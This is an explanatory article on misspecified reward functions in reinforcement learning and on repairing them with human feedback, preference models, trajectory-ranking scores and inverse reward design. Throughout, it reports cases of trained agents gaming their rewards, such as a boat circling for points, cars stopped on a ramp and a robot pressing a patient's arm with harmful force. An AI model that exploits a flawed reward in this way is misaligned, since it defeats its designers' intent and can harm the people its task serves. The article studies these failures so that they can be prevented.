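# Correcting a misspecified reward function with human feedback

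## How a reward function comes to be misspecified

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, receives a number after each action it takes in some environment, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total as large as possible. A reward function sets those numbers. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For most other tasks, such as driving or dosing insulin, a person has to write the function, and they often leave out something they care about or give it the wrong weight. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on preventing the resulting failures, calls rewards for complex tasks "nearly always misspecified in practice". A designer who finds such a fault can repair the reward function instead of discarding it, using feedback from people who watch the agent and say what it does wrong.

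### Policies, returns and the definition

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A simplified boat race has two states, racing and finished. While racing, the agent can either finish, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, or circle a buoy, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in the racing state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.95, finishing at once has a return of 10, while circling for ever has a return of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …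 = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Circling for a while and then finishing has a return between 10 and 20. The optimal policy, meaning the one with the highest expected return, is therefore to circle for ever, so further training on this reward function will not make the agent finish the race.

Suppose the designer only wanted a finished race, and on reflection would give 10 for finishing and nothing for circling. That is the intended reward; the numbers above are the written reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a definition that fits the case. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the intended reward, π̂ a policy that is optimal for the written reward, and π⋆ one that is optimal for the intended reward. The written reward is misspecified when

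J(π̂) < J(π⋆).

For the boat, J(π̂) is 0 and J(π⋆) is 10. If the reward for the buoy were cut from 1 to 0.4, endless circling would return 8, less than the 10 from finishing, so the optimal policy would be to finish. The written reward would still be wrong about the buoy, but by this definition it would not need repair.

The definition presupposes an intended reward, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers stipulate one in their experiments, and their choices sometimes differ. In a simulator of a patient with type 1 diabetes, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the expected cost of treatment as the intended reward and a measure of health risk as the written one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did the reverse, taking the patient's health as the intended reward and writing a reward that puts cost first.

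### Why the number of errors is a poor guide

Training moves the agent towards whatever is rewarded. If the reward for a single transition is too high, that transition can determine the agent's whole behaviour, as the buoy does, provided the agent can reach it and repeat it. A reward that is too low usually matters only when the best policy has to pass through that transition. A reward function can therefore be wrong almost everywhere and still have the right optimal policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build on the converse idea that when a written reward function leads to very bad behaviour, correcting a few transitions may be enough to fix it.

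*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, a written reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe, because whenever one set of rooms has a higher written total than another, its intended total is at least as high. Omitting the bedroom as well makes the reward unsafe. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the second job is worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, an omission is safe as long as everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any one thing that remains. Rounding off differences can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a written reward of 1 for each is safe. If the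 kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is unsafe because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (really worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The test in this example is stricter than the return-based definition because two rewards fail it if they rank any two policies in opposite order, even if neither policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can pass only if one of them ranks all policies equally. Nearly every written reward fails such a test, so the test can't identify which rewards need repair.

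Experiments confirm that errors in a reward function have uneven effects. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained agents on each. The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases. The faulty and intended rewards were positively correlated in most cases, often strongly, so weak correlation does not explain these falls. As the team enlarged the agents' neural networks, the faulty reward tended to rise while the intended reward fell, abruptly in four of the nine cases. Testing a reward on a small network can therefore miss harm that appears with a larger one.

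*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how reward errors affect language models trained with policy gradient, a family of methods that shifts probability towards outputs with above-average reward. A wrong reward has a negligible effect if the starting model almost never produces the output. The effect is also usually negligible if the wrong reward is below the starting model's average, unless the output is the best one. Some errors even help, because training can stall for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre output that the model already produces often, and wrongly giving that output a low reward can prevent the stall. The proofs assume a simplified model, exact gradients and a single prompt. In tests on real language models, accuracy measures that weight errors by their harm typically predicted training results better than a plain count of wrong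 rankings, although the predictions were still sometimes weak.

### Five causes

The simplest cause is that the written reward omits an objective. In the pandemic task of Pan and colleagues, the agent raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The written reward covers infections and the severity of the rules, while the intended reward also covers the rules' political consequences. The larger network tightened the rules early, before hospitals showed any strain, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This policy scores very well on the written reward. It counts as a failure only because strict rules without a visible reason may provoke unrest, and a reader who gives that risk little weight might well prefer it.

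A reward function can include every relevant objective and still weight them wrongly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined nine published driving rewards by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. The team then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would score driving below staying parked. If a completed trip returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −90, for example, the break-even point is one crash in ten trips. Even the strictest of the nine would score driving above parking for a car that crashed almost 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards do not apply. One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that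 an unskilled agent facing a heavy one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a light penalty and raise it to its proper weight as the driving improves.

The boat race above is a simplified version of a well-known case from the game Coast Runners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported that the designers wanted a fast finish and rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent went round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again. Each reward looks sensible on its own, and the mistake is in how the rewards add up. DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to make learning easier. Shaping is common, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers on autonomous driving they surveyed.

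Other rewards fail in a situation that the designer never considered. In the traffic task of Pan and colleagues, cars join a motorway from an on-ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The intended reward favours short average journey times, but the written reward favours high average speed. The two mostly agree while every car keeps moving. Smaller networks learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their own cars on the ramp so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. In an invented example, nineteen cars at 30 metres per second and one at a standstill average 28.5, while twenty cars that slow to 28 for the merge average only 28. The stopped car lowers the average speed only slightly, even though its journey never ends. In a hide-and-seek game that the same paper cites, there was no penalty for leaving the play area, and the hiding agents learned to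 run away from the seekers indefinitely.

A fifth cause is a false belief about what the agent's actions do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches will write a reward that makes the agent press the unsafe one. The supervisor has a clear aim that the agent could achieve, but any reward that produced the right result would look wrong to the supervisor, who would expect it to send the agent to the unsafe state. The paper therefore defines misspecification by the user's expectations, without assuming an intended reward.

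These causes overlap, and the on-ramp example could also count as a left-out objective. The distinctions still matter for repair because each cause would require the designer to learn something different: a forgotten cost, a better number, the size of a sum, the existence of a situation, or a fact about the machine.

### What people can supply

Human feedback comes in several forms. A user can watch a run and mark the wrong actions, compare two trajectories and say which they prefer, or answer questions about states, such as whether the agent should ever enter a particular one. Someone who can do the task can demonstrate it, and an algorithm can infer the reward that would explain what they did. A designer can choose between candidate reward functions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists further forms, including numerical scores, and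 notes that demonstrations require a person who already knows roughly how to do the task well. That rules them out for, say, a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape. Scores require a consistent scale. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that people could give comparisons more easily than scores in some domains. Their raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and answered in three to five seconds.

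To learn from preferences, an algorithm needs a rule that links them to rewards. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model. If r(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, the probability that a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)))).

If two trajectories have returns of 3 and 1, the difference is 2, and the model predicts that the person picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Equal returns give 0.5. Elo chess ratings similarly turn a difference in points into a chance of winning. The algorithm adjusts the reward function to make the answers people gave as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over those answers. Under the boat's written reward, finishing the race has a return of 10 and circling endlessly has a return of 20, so the model predicts only about a 1 in 22,000 chance that a person prefers finishing. Even one such answer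 is therefore strong evidence against that reward.

People make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.88 above to about 0.84. *RoDiF* (2026), a paper on training robots from unreliable feedback, takes a more basic objection to the formula from earlier work. If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, two clips in which it falls short have equal returns, yet a person will tend to prefer the one in which it was getting closer.

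Every form of repair rests on the premise that people recognise bad behaviour more easily than they write a correct reward. The boat and the blocked ramp make this plausible, since anyone who watches either can see the fault. Knox and colleagues say only that judging one trajectory better than another is "sometimes easy". Leike and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that judging outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. They say it holds for many tasks and name exceptions such as yes-or-no questions. The premise still needs testing, and the tests are often indirect. In the insulin task used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a run lasts 5,760 five-minute steps, or twenty days of doses. Enough answers from experts would have cost too much, so a program that knew the intended reward compared the runs instead. The results therefore do not show whether a doctor could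 reliably pick the better of two such records.

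## Revising a reward by hand

Most designers repair a reward function by trial and error. They train an agent on the reward, watch what it does, edit the reward and train again until the behaviour satisfies them. In the simplified boat race, a designer who saw the boat circling the buoy might cut the buoy's reward from 1 to 0.6. Endless circling would then return 0.6/(1 − 0.95) = 12, still more than the 10 for finishing, so the next boat would circle too. The boat would finish only after a second cut, to 0.4.

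Knox and colleagues asked teams that had published driving rewards how they had designed them. Eight teams described their process, and all eight had used some version of trial and error, writing the reward as a weighted sum of terms and changing the weights or the terms until the car drove satisfactorily. The practice extends beyond driving. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

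Revising a reward by trial and error catches blatant faults. Knox and colleagues found no driving agent that had learned to exploit a catastrophic loophole, and they think trial and error is probably the reason, since a designer who saw such behavior would have changed the reward. Yet most of the rewards they tested still gave a crash a higher return than staying parked, a fault designers can miss because watching an agent shows them only the behavior it learned.

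Knox and colleagues object in principle to revising a reward by trial and error. A reward function defines the problem, while a training algorithm is one candidate solution, and they argue that the problem should not change to make one solution look good. In practice, designers also probably train the final agent for longer than the test agents, so the reward ends up being used under conditions that nobody observed. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is tuning a shaping term kept separate from the true reward, or editing the true reward because watching the agent changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

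### What thirty experts did

Booth and colleagues tested the loop on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, from four American research universities. Each spent an hour on a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it ate on the step before. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose a training algorithm, its settings, and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The ten best submissions earned a $10 bonus.

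The score itself would have made a good reward function, giving the agent 1 when it is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97 per cent of the participants shaped their rewards, for instance by rewarding the agent for quenching its thirst. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions each.

The team checked each submitted reward function by calculating its optimal policy and comparing that policy's score with the best achievable. The pass rate was 83 per cent when food and water lay in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent when they lay in opposite corners. More than half of the experts therefore failed to specify the second task, even though they had only four reward values to set and the game was simple enough to solve exactly.

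The main cause was that people rated each state on its own merits. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 to being both, which they considered the worst. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. Each value looks sensible, but the optimal policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting about 0.3 per step.

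A rough calculation shows why, assuming the walk between food and water takes nine steps. The agent eats for about ten steps at 1 each before it gets thirsty. It then spends one step at −0.35 and eight at −1 walking to the water, and nine steps at 0.3 walking back. That comes to about 4.4 over 28 steps, or 0.16 a step, even if the agent doesn't get thirsty again on the way back. Drinking is useful only because it lets the agent eat, but the participant had rewarded drinking so generously that the agent had no reason to go on and eat.

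About 83 per cent of the participants rated states in this way, and only 30 per cent remarked on how rewards add up over time. Participants who noticed the problem did not always avoid it. One said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", but the same participant wrote a reward function that gives 0.5 for that state. The paper uses this function as its example of one that works only in the easier layouts.

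### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function can also be overfitted, meaning that it works with the algorithm and settings the designer used to tune it but does badly with others. In the repaired boat reward, the buoy's value of 0.4 works when the discount factor is 0.95. At 0.99, endless circling returns 0.4/(1 − 0.99) = 40, so the boat goes back to circling. Removing the buoy's reward altogether would have avoided this problem.

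To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by the true score their agents collected during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, and ranked them again. The rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a Kendall's tau-b (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1) between 0.04 and 0.12. Agents trained on one reward function, which gave −1 to three of the four states and 0.1 to the fourth, collected about 94,000 points on average with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. When the researchers compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions written by participants, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The true score is summed over all of training, so slow learning and bad final behaviour both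 lower it.

The team also looked for overfitting among the participants. They took the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, and retrained all of those people's rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 per cent), another reward they had tried beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. One participant had tried a reward that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, then submitted one that scored 1,031. The 20,000-point threshold is low, at 2 per cent of the highest possible total. The test also does not take into account which algorithm each participant chose, so some of the 15 may have lost nothing with their own algorithm.

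### Scoring a reward before training

Each round of trial and error needs a training run, and the verdict depends on the algorithm. A designer can avoid both problems by comparing the reward directly with a person's judgement of some recorded trajectories. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It is Kendall's tau-b again, this time between a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return:

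TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means that the rankings agree on every pair, and −1 means that they disagree on every pair.

The paper has a driving example with four items. A safe arrival returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The fourth item is a mixture of trajectories, a car that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time, and its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks them in the order arrival, risky car, parked car, crash. Suppose a cautious person would rather leave the car parked than accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Of the six pairs, the person and the reward agree on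 five and disagree on one, so TAC = (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 0.67. The designer can now make the crash penalty heavier and recalculate at once:

| Return for a crash | Expected return of the risky car | Pairs in agreement | Pairs in disagreement | Pairs tied by the reward | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

One well-known safe form of shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over an endless trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every trajectory from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The Hungry Thirsty participants could have used this form of shaping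 to encourage drinking without making it an end in itself.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the reward function is correct. The coefficient weights every pair equally, although a single wrong reward can determine an agent's behaviour, and it covers only the trajectories that someone has ranked. A reward function that scores 1 on the four trajectories above could still give the highest return to a fifth in which the car drives in circles.

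In a first study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Seeing the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) increased by 41 per cent the rate at which they picked a reward that trained a good agent. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the paper's authors acted as the domain expert and had marked the better trajectory in 148 pairs of video clips. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the return that their current weights gave to each clip. Six of the eleven also saw the TAC score, which updated after each edit.

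The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and counted landings on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for the group that saw the score and 0.20 for the group of five that did not, and the difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042, one-sided). In a group of five, a mean of 0.20 with the reported standard error of 0.20 essentially means that one person's reward worked practically every time and the other four practically never worked. The result is encouraging, but with groups this small, one or two participants could have changed it. The group with the score also reported 30 per cent less workload on a standard questionnaire, though they edited their weights almost as often as the others, 44 times on average against 50.

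### From a score to a training loss

That much manual work led Muslimani and colleagues to automate the tuning. An algorithm that improves a reward function in small steps needs a measure that changes smoothly, and TAC jumps whenever a pair changes order. Their substitute, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. The loss to minimise is 1 minus this average.

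The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is the cross-entropy loss from the Bradley-Terry model, and the two differ most on pairs that the current reward gets badly wrong. Suppose α is 1 and the current reward gives the rejected trajectory a return 5 higher than the preferred one. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is then 0.99, so the pair has a strong effect on the reward, while the slope of Soft-TAC is 0.0002, so the pair has almost none. Soft-TAC's small slope helps if the person clicked the wrong button but is a drawback if the person was right. For example, the boat's original reward gives circling a return 10 higher than finishing, so a learner that started from that reward and used Soft-TAC with α at 1 would barely react to someone who preferred the finish.

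The paper proves that, as α grows without limit, flipped answers leave the best reward unchanged if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The measured gains are smaller than this proof might suggest. With the human preferences from the Lunar Lander study, rewards learned by Soft-TAC led to a success rate of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for cross-entropy, but the difference could be due to chance. The game's standard reward led to a success rate of 1.00. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, agents trained on either kind of learned reward collected only about 40 per cent as much reward as agents trained on the true reward.

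Soft-TAC did clearly better in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where its agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, against 277.7 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy had settled on a weight of 0.5 for progress along the track, compared with Soft-TAC's 7.0, because a few pairs that the model could not fit cancelled out the effect of the rest. However, the researchers derived the preferences from lap times, not from human judgments of the races.

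### Reward code from language models

Language models can now take over the editing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes 14 such methods and related precursors as versions of one loop. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. The system may screen these for errors. It then trains an agent on each, evaluates the agents, keeps the best reward or rewards, and asks the model for improved versions. In one run of a method called Eureka, the model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm learning to press a button. The resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model figures on how the value of each term in it had changed during training.

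People can help a language model revise reward code in two ways. With Text2Reward, a person watches videos of the trained agent and comments in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the code in response. With REvolve, people choose the better of two videos. The system converts their choices into Elo ratings and uses these to select the reward programs that the model mutates or combines next. It also adds people's written criticisms to the model's instructions. REvolve is meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to express as a number.

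Many methods don't involve people. Eureka ranks its rewards by a success measure that someone has already programmed, but writing such a measure requires much of what a designer with a misspecified reward lacks. RDA shows still frames to a model that can interpret images and asks it how much of the task the agent has completed.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods on 21 simulated robotics tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. The researchers ranked REvolve's rewards with each benchmark's own measure instead of using human judges, so its lead is evidence for its search method but doesn't show how much human judgments help.

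The researchers also switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, and only four clearly helped. One was to judge each reward by the agent from the point in training when its return was highest, instead of by the final agent. They built two new methods by adding a few simple choices to RDA, and these methods ranked first and second overall.

Later rounds of revision helped less, probably because the model mostly adjusted weights. They also did not bring the code closer to the benchmark's own reward. Over five rounds on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance between the two fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. Agents can still improve, since very different rewards can share an optimal policy, but the loop is not recovering a hidden correct reward.

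To check whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips. Their ratings of whether the agent had completed its task agreed well with the benchmark on robot-arm tasks (a rank correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for robots that assist a patient (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid agents earned more than three-quarters of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Part of the problem was the benchmark itself, which gave about as much reward to two hand-written programs, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked on the spot. An agent that scored well at scratching a patient's itch once pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

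Two raters who know the project well are a small sample, though few people would dispute those examples. The image-reading model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark as the raters' for weak agents. For strong agents, where accuracy mattered most, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.23 for the raters. The model had also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. People noticed the problem and had the clips filmed again.

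## Inferring the intended reward from the written one

Even after careful revision by hand, a reward is still a single function, and the agent takes every number in it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that the agent should instead treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, but after she releases the robot, it comes across lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in. However, a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on Alice's maps, because they contained no lava. The missing penalty is therefore no sign that she doesn't mind the robot entering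 lava, and a robot can infer this if it has the maps she used.

### The likelihood and the posterior

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as the number of steps taken or of grass tiles crossed. If φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of a trajectory ξ, its return is w·φ(ξ), where w is the list of weights. Let w̃ be the written weights, w* the intended ones, and φ̃ the average feature totals of an agent that optimises w̃ in the training environment. The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a reward if the training behaviour it produces is good by the intended reward:

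P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. At 0 the designer picks at random, and at high values almost always picks the best available. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the agent's updated belief about the intended weights:

P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior, the agent's belief before it saw the written reward. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over every reward the designer could have written, each with its own feature totals φ.

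In a small example, a robot earns 12 for reaching its target and loses 1 per step. On the only training map, it can cut across three grass tiles, which takes 4 steps, or go round on dirt, which takes 6. The intended weight for a grass tile is equally likely to be 0 or −2. The designer had two rewards to choose from, one producing each route, and chose the one that sends the robot round. Under the intended reward, going round returns 6 for either weight, while cutting across returns 8 if the weight is 0 and 2 if it is −2. With β = 1, the designer would choose this reward with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁸) = 0.12 if the weight is 0, and e⁶/(e⁶ + e²) = 0.98 if it is −2. The probability that the intended weight is −2 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.12) = 0.89.

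The constant Z includes the alternative that the designer passed over. Without Z, both hypotheses would have received the same value, e⁶, and the robot would have learned nothing.

If lava is added to the list of features, its weight doesn't affect any of these returns, because neither training route touches lava. The weight therefore drops out of the calculation. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to lava weights of 0 and −10, it still does, even though the written reward gives lava a weight of 0.

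In realistic problems Z is very hard to calculate, because there may be infinitely many rewards the designer could have written, and the agent has to solve a planning problem to find φ for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first replaces the full set of rewards with a random sample. The second sums over possible trajectories instead of rewards, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring a reward from demonstrations. The agent works out what the written reward would make it do in training, then learns from that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

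### Planning with uncertain weights

Suppose the robot now has to cross a stream of lava one tile wide. Going straight across takes 4 steps, and using a gap in the stream takes 10.

| Route | Return if lava is harmless | Return if lava costs 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 8 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Through the gap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally uses only the first column of returns and drives through the lava. A robot that maximises the average return also drives through the lava, because averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with a single reward made of the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory with the best worst-case return across that sample, which takes the robot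 through the gap.

This kind of caution needs a reference point. If the robot measures every return relative to going straight across, that route scores 0 for certain, while the gap scores −6 if lava is harmless and 4 if it is not. The gap's worst case is now −6, so the same cautious rule sends the robot into the lava. The researchers tried several reference points. The best was the average behaviour that the written reward produced in training, which makes a robot in doubt try to act much as it did in training. They suspect this worked because their test maps resembled the training maps.

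The planner can apply the worst case by finding either the single worst set of weights for a whole trajectory or the worst weights for each step separately. The second method is more pessimistic but proved much more robust, probably because a small sample may contain no single set of weights that heavily penalizes every dangerous terrain.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same effect in a method that learns from demonstrations. In a small grid, the agent knows the reward of every tile except one, which it is very unsure about at first. When it plans on average rewards, it values the move towards the unknown tile at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it crosses the tile. When it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the value of moving towards the tile falls to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

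### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest test, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A second test modelled reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training. When the robot encountered lava, the first sensor registered it as grass and the second as the target. A written reward that relies on the second sensor therefore rewards the robot for reaching lava. Since a reward based on the first sensor would have worked equally well in training, the cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors register as the target. In both tests, robots using inverse reward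 design touched lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

Real robots rarely have a sensor that directly detects a hazard such as lava. In two harder tests, the robot received only 50 numbers for each tile, whose average and spread depended on the terrain. When the written reward was a linear function of these raw numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When the designer instead trained a classifier to label each tile as dirt, grass or target, and attached rewards to the labels, every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava and had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava tile as a target.

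No person designed a reward for these tests. The likelihood assumes that someone chose the written reward because it works well in training, but in the two simple tests the researchers drew it at random. The results show that a cautious robot can avoid unfamiliar terrain, but they provide little evidence about whether the model of the designer is right.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

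A finished reward shows which behaviour its designer considers best in training, but very little about how they rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice likes low fares, would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the program switches to the $7 non-stop flight she wanted, and she considers the reward finished. But she has forgotten about overnight flights, and the program later buys one. One-shot inverse reward design can't prevent this, because her final reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best of those on offer.

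Active inverse reward design would ask Alice to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the second, so the program learns that avoiding the night matters more to her than saving $2. It then updates its posterior with the formula above. Z is easy to calculate because it has only one term for each of the few rewards the designer can choose from.

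The algorithm picks the question with the highest expected information gain. This is the uncertainty about the designer's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the intended reward were known. Suppose the algorithm assigns equal probability to Alice, the designer, hating overnight flights and to her not minding them. If each possibility implies a definite and opposite answer, the question provides 1 bit of information. If she would give the answer that matches her preference only 90 per cent of the time, it provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If she would answer at random either way, it provides none, although her answer is just as hard to predict.

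There are two kinds of question. In a discrete query, the designer chooses from a short list of complete rewards. In a feature query, most of the weights are fixed and the designer sets one or a few others, for example with a slider, while watching how the behaviour changes.

Mindermann and colleagues tested both on a flight-buying task, with 100 flights described by 20 features, and on a grid with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. After each answer they measured regret, which is how far the agent's return under the intended reward fell short of the best possible in new environments. Offering the full list of rewards at once, as the one-shot method does, gave the best result on the first question. Short lists did better after as few as five questions, even when the researchers picked the questions at random and let the one-shot method repeat its question 20 times. Choosing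 questions for information gain improved the results substantially further. Building each question one reward at a time worked as well as searching through 10,000 random questions.

A program generated all the answers, using the same formula and the same β that the algorithm uses to interpret them. A human designer's answers would fit that formula less well, particularly when comparing two rewards that both lead to odd behaviour. Questions about a single training environment also cannot reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from it, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to lava.

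### Using several environments

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) tries to deal with absent features by collecting the environments that an agent meets in use. The designer answers the same question separately in each environment of a batch, and the posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next. The agent plans cautiously until it is sure of the reward. In simulated grids, this method found the exact intended reward after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. The single-environment method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 updates but never found the intended reward. When new features appeared with every batch, learning took about 40 updates.

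Each update requires an answer, so a question asked about ten environments needs ten answers, and batching saves the designer less work than the number of questions suggests. Liampas also tried combining the answers in each batch into a single verdict, but the method stopped working. A program again supplied the answers, and both methods picked questions in a way that took little computation, so the comparison may not hold for the stronger versions that Mindermann and colleagues tested.

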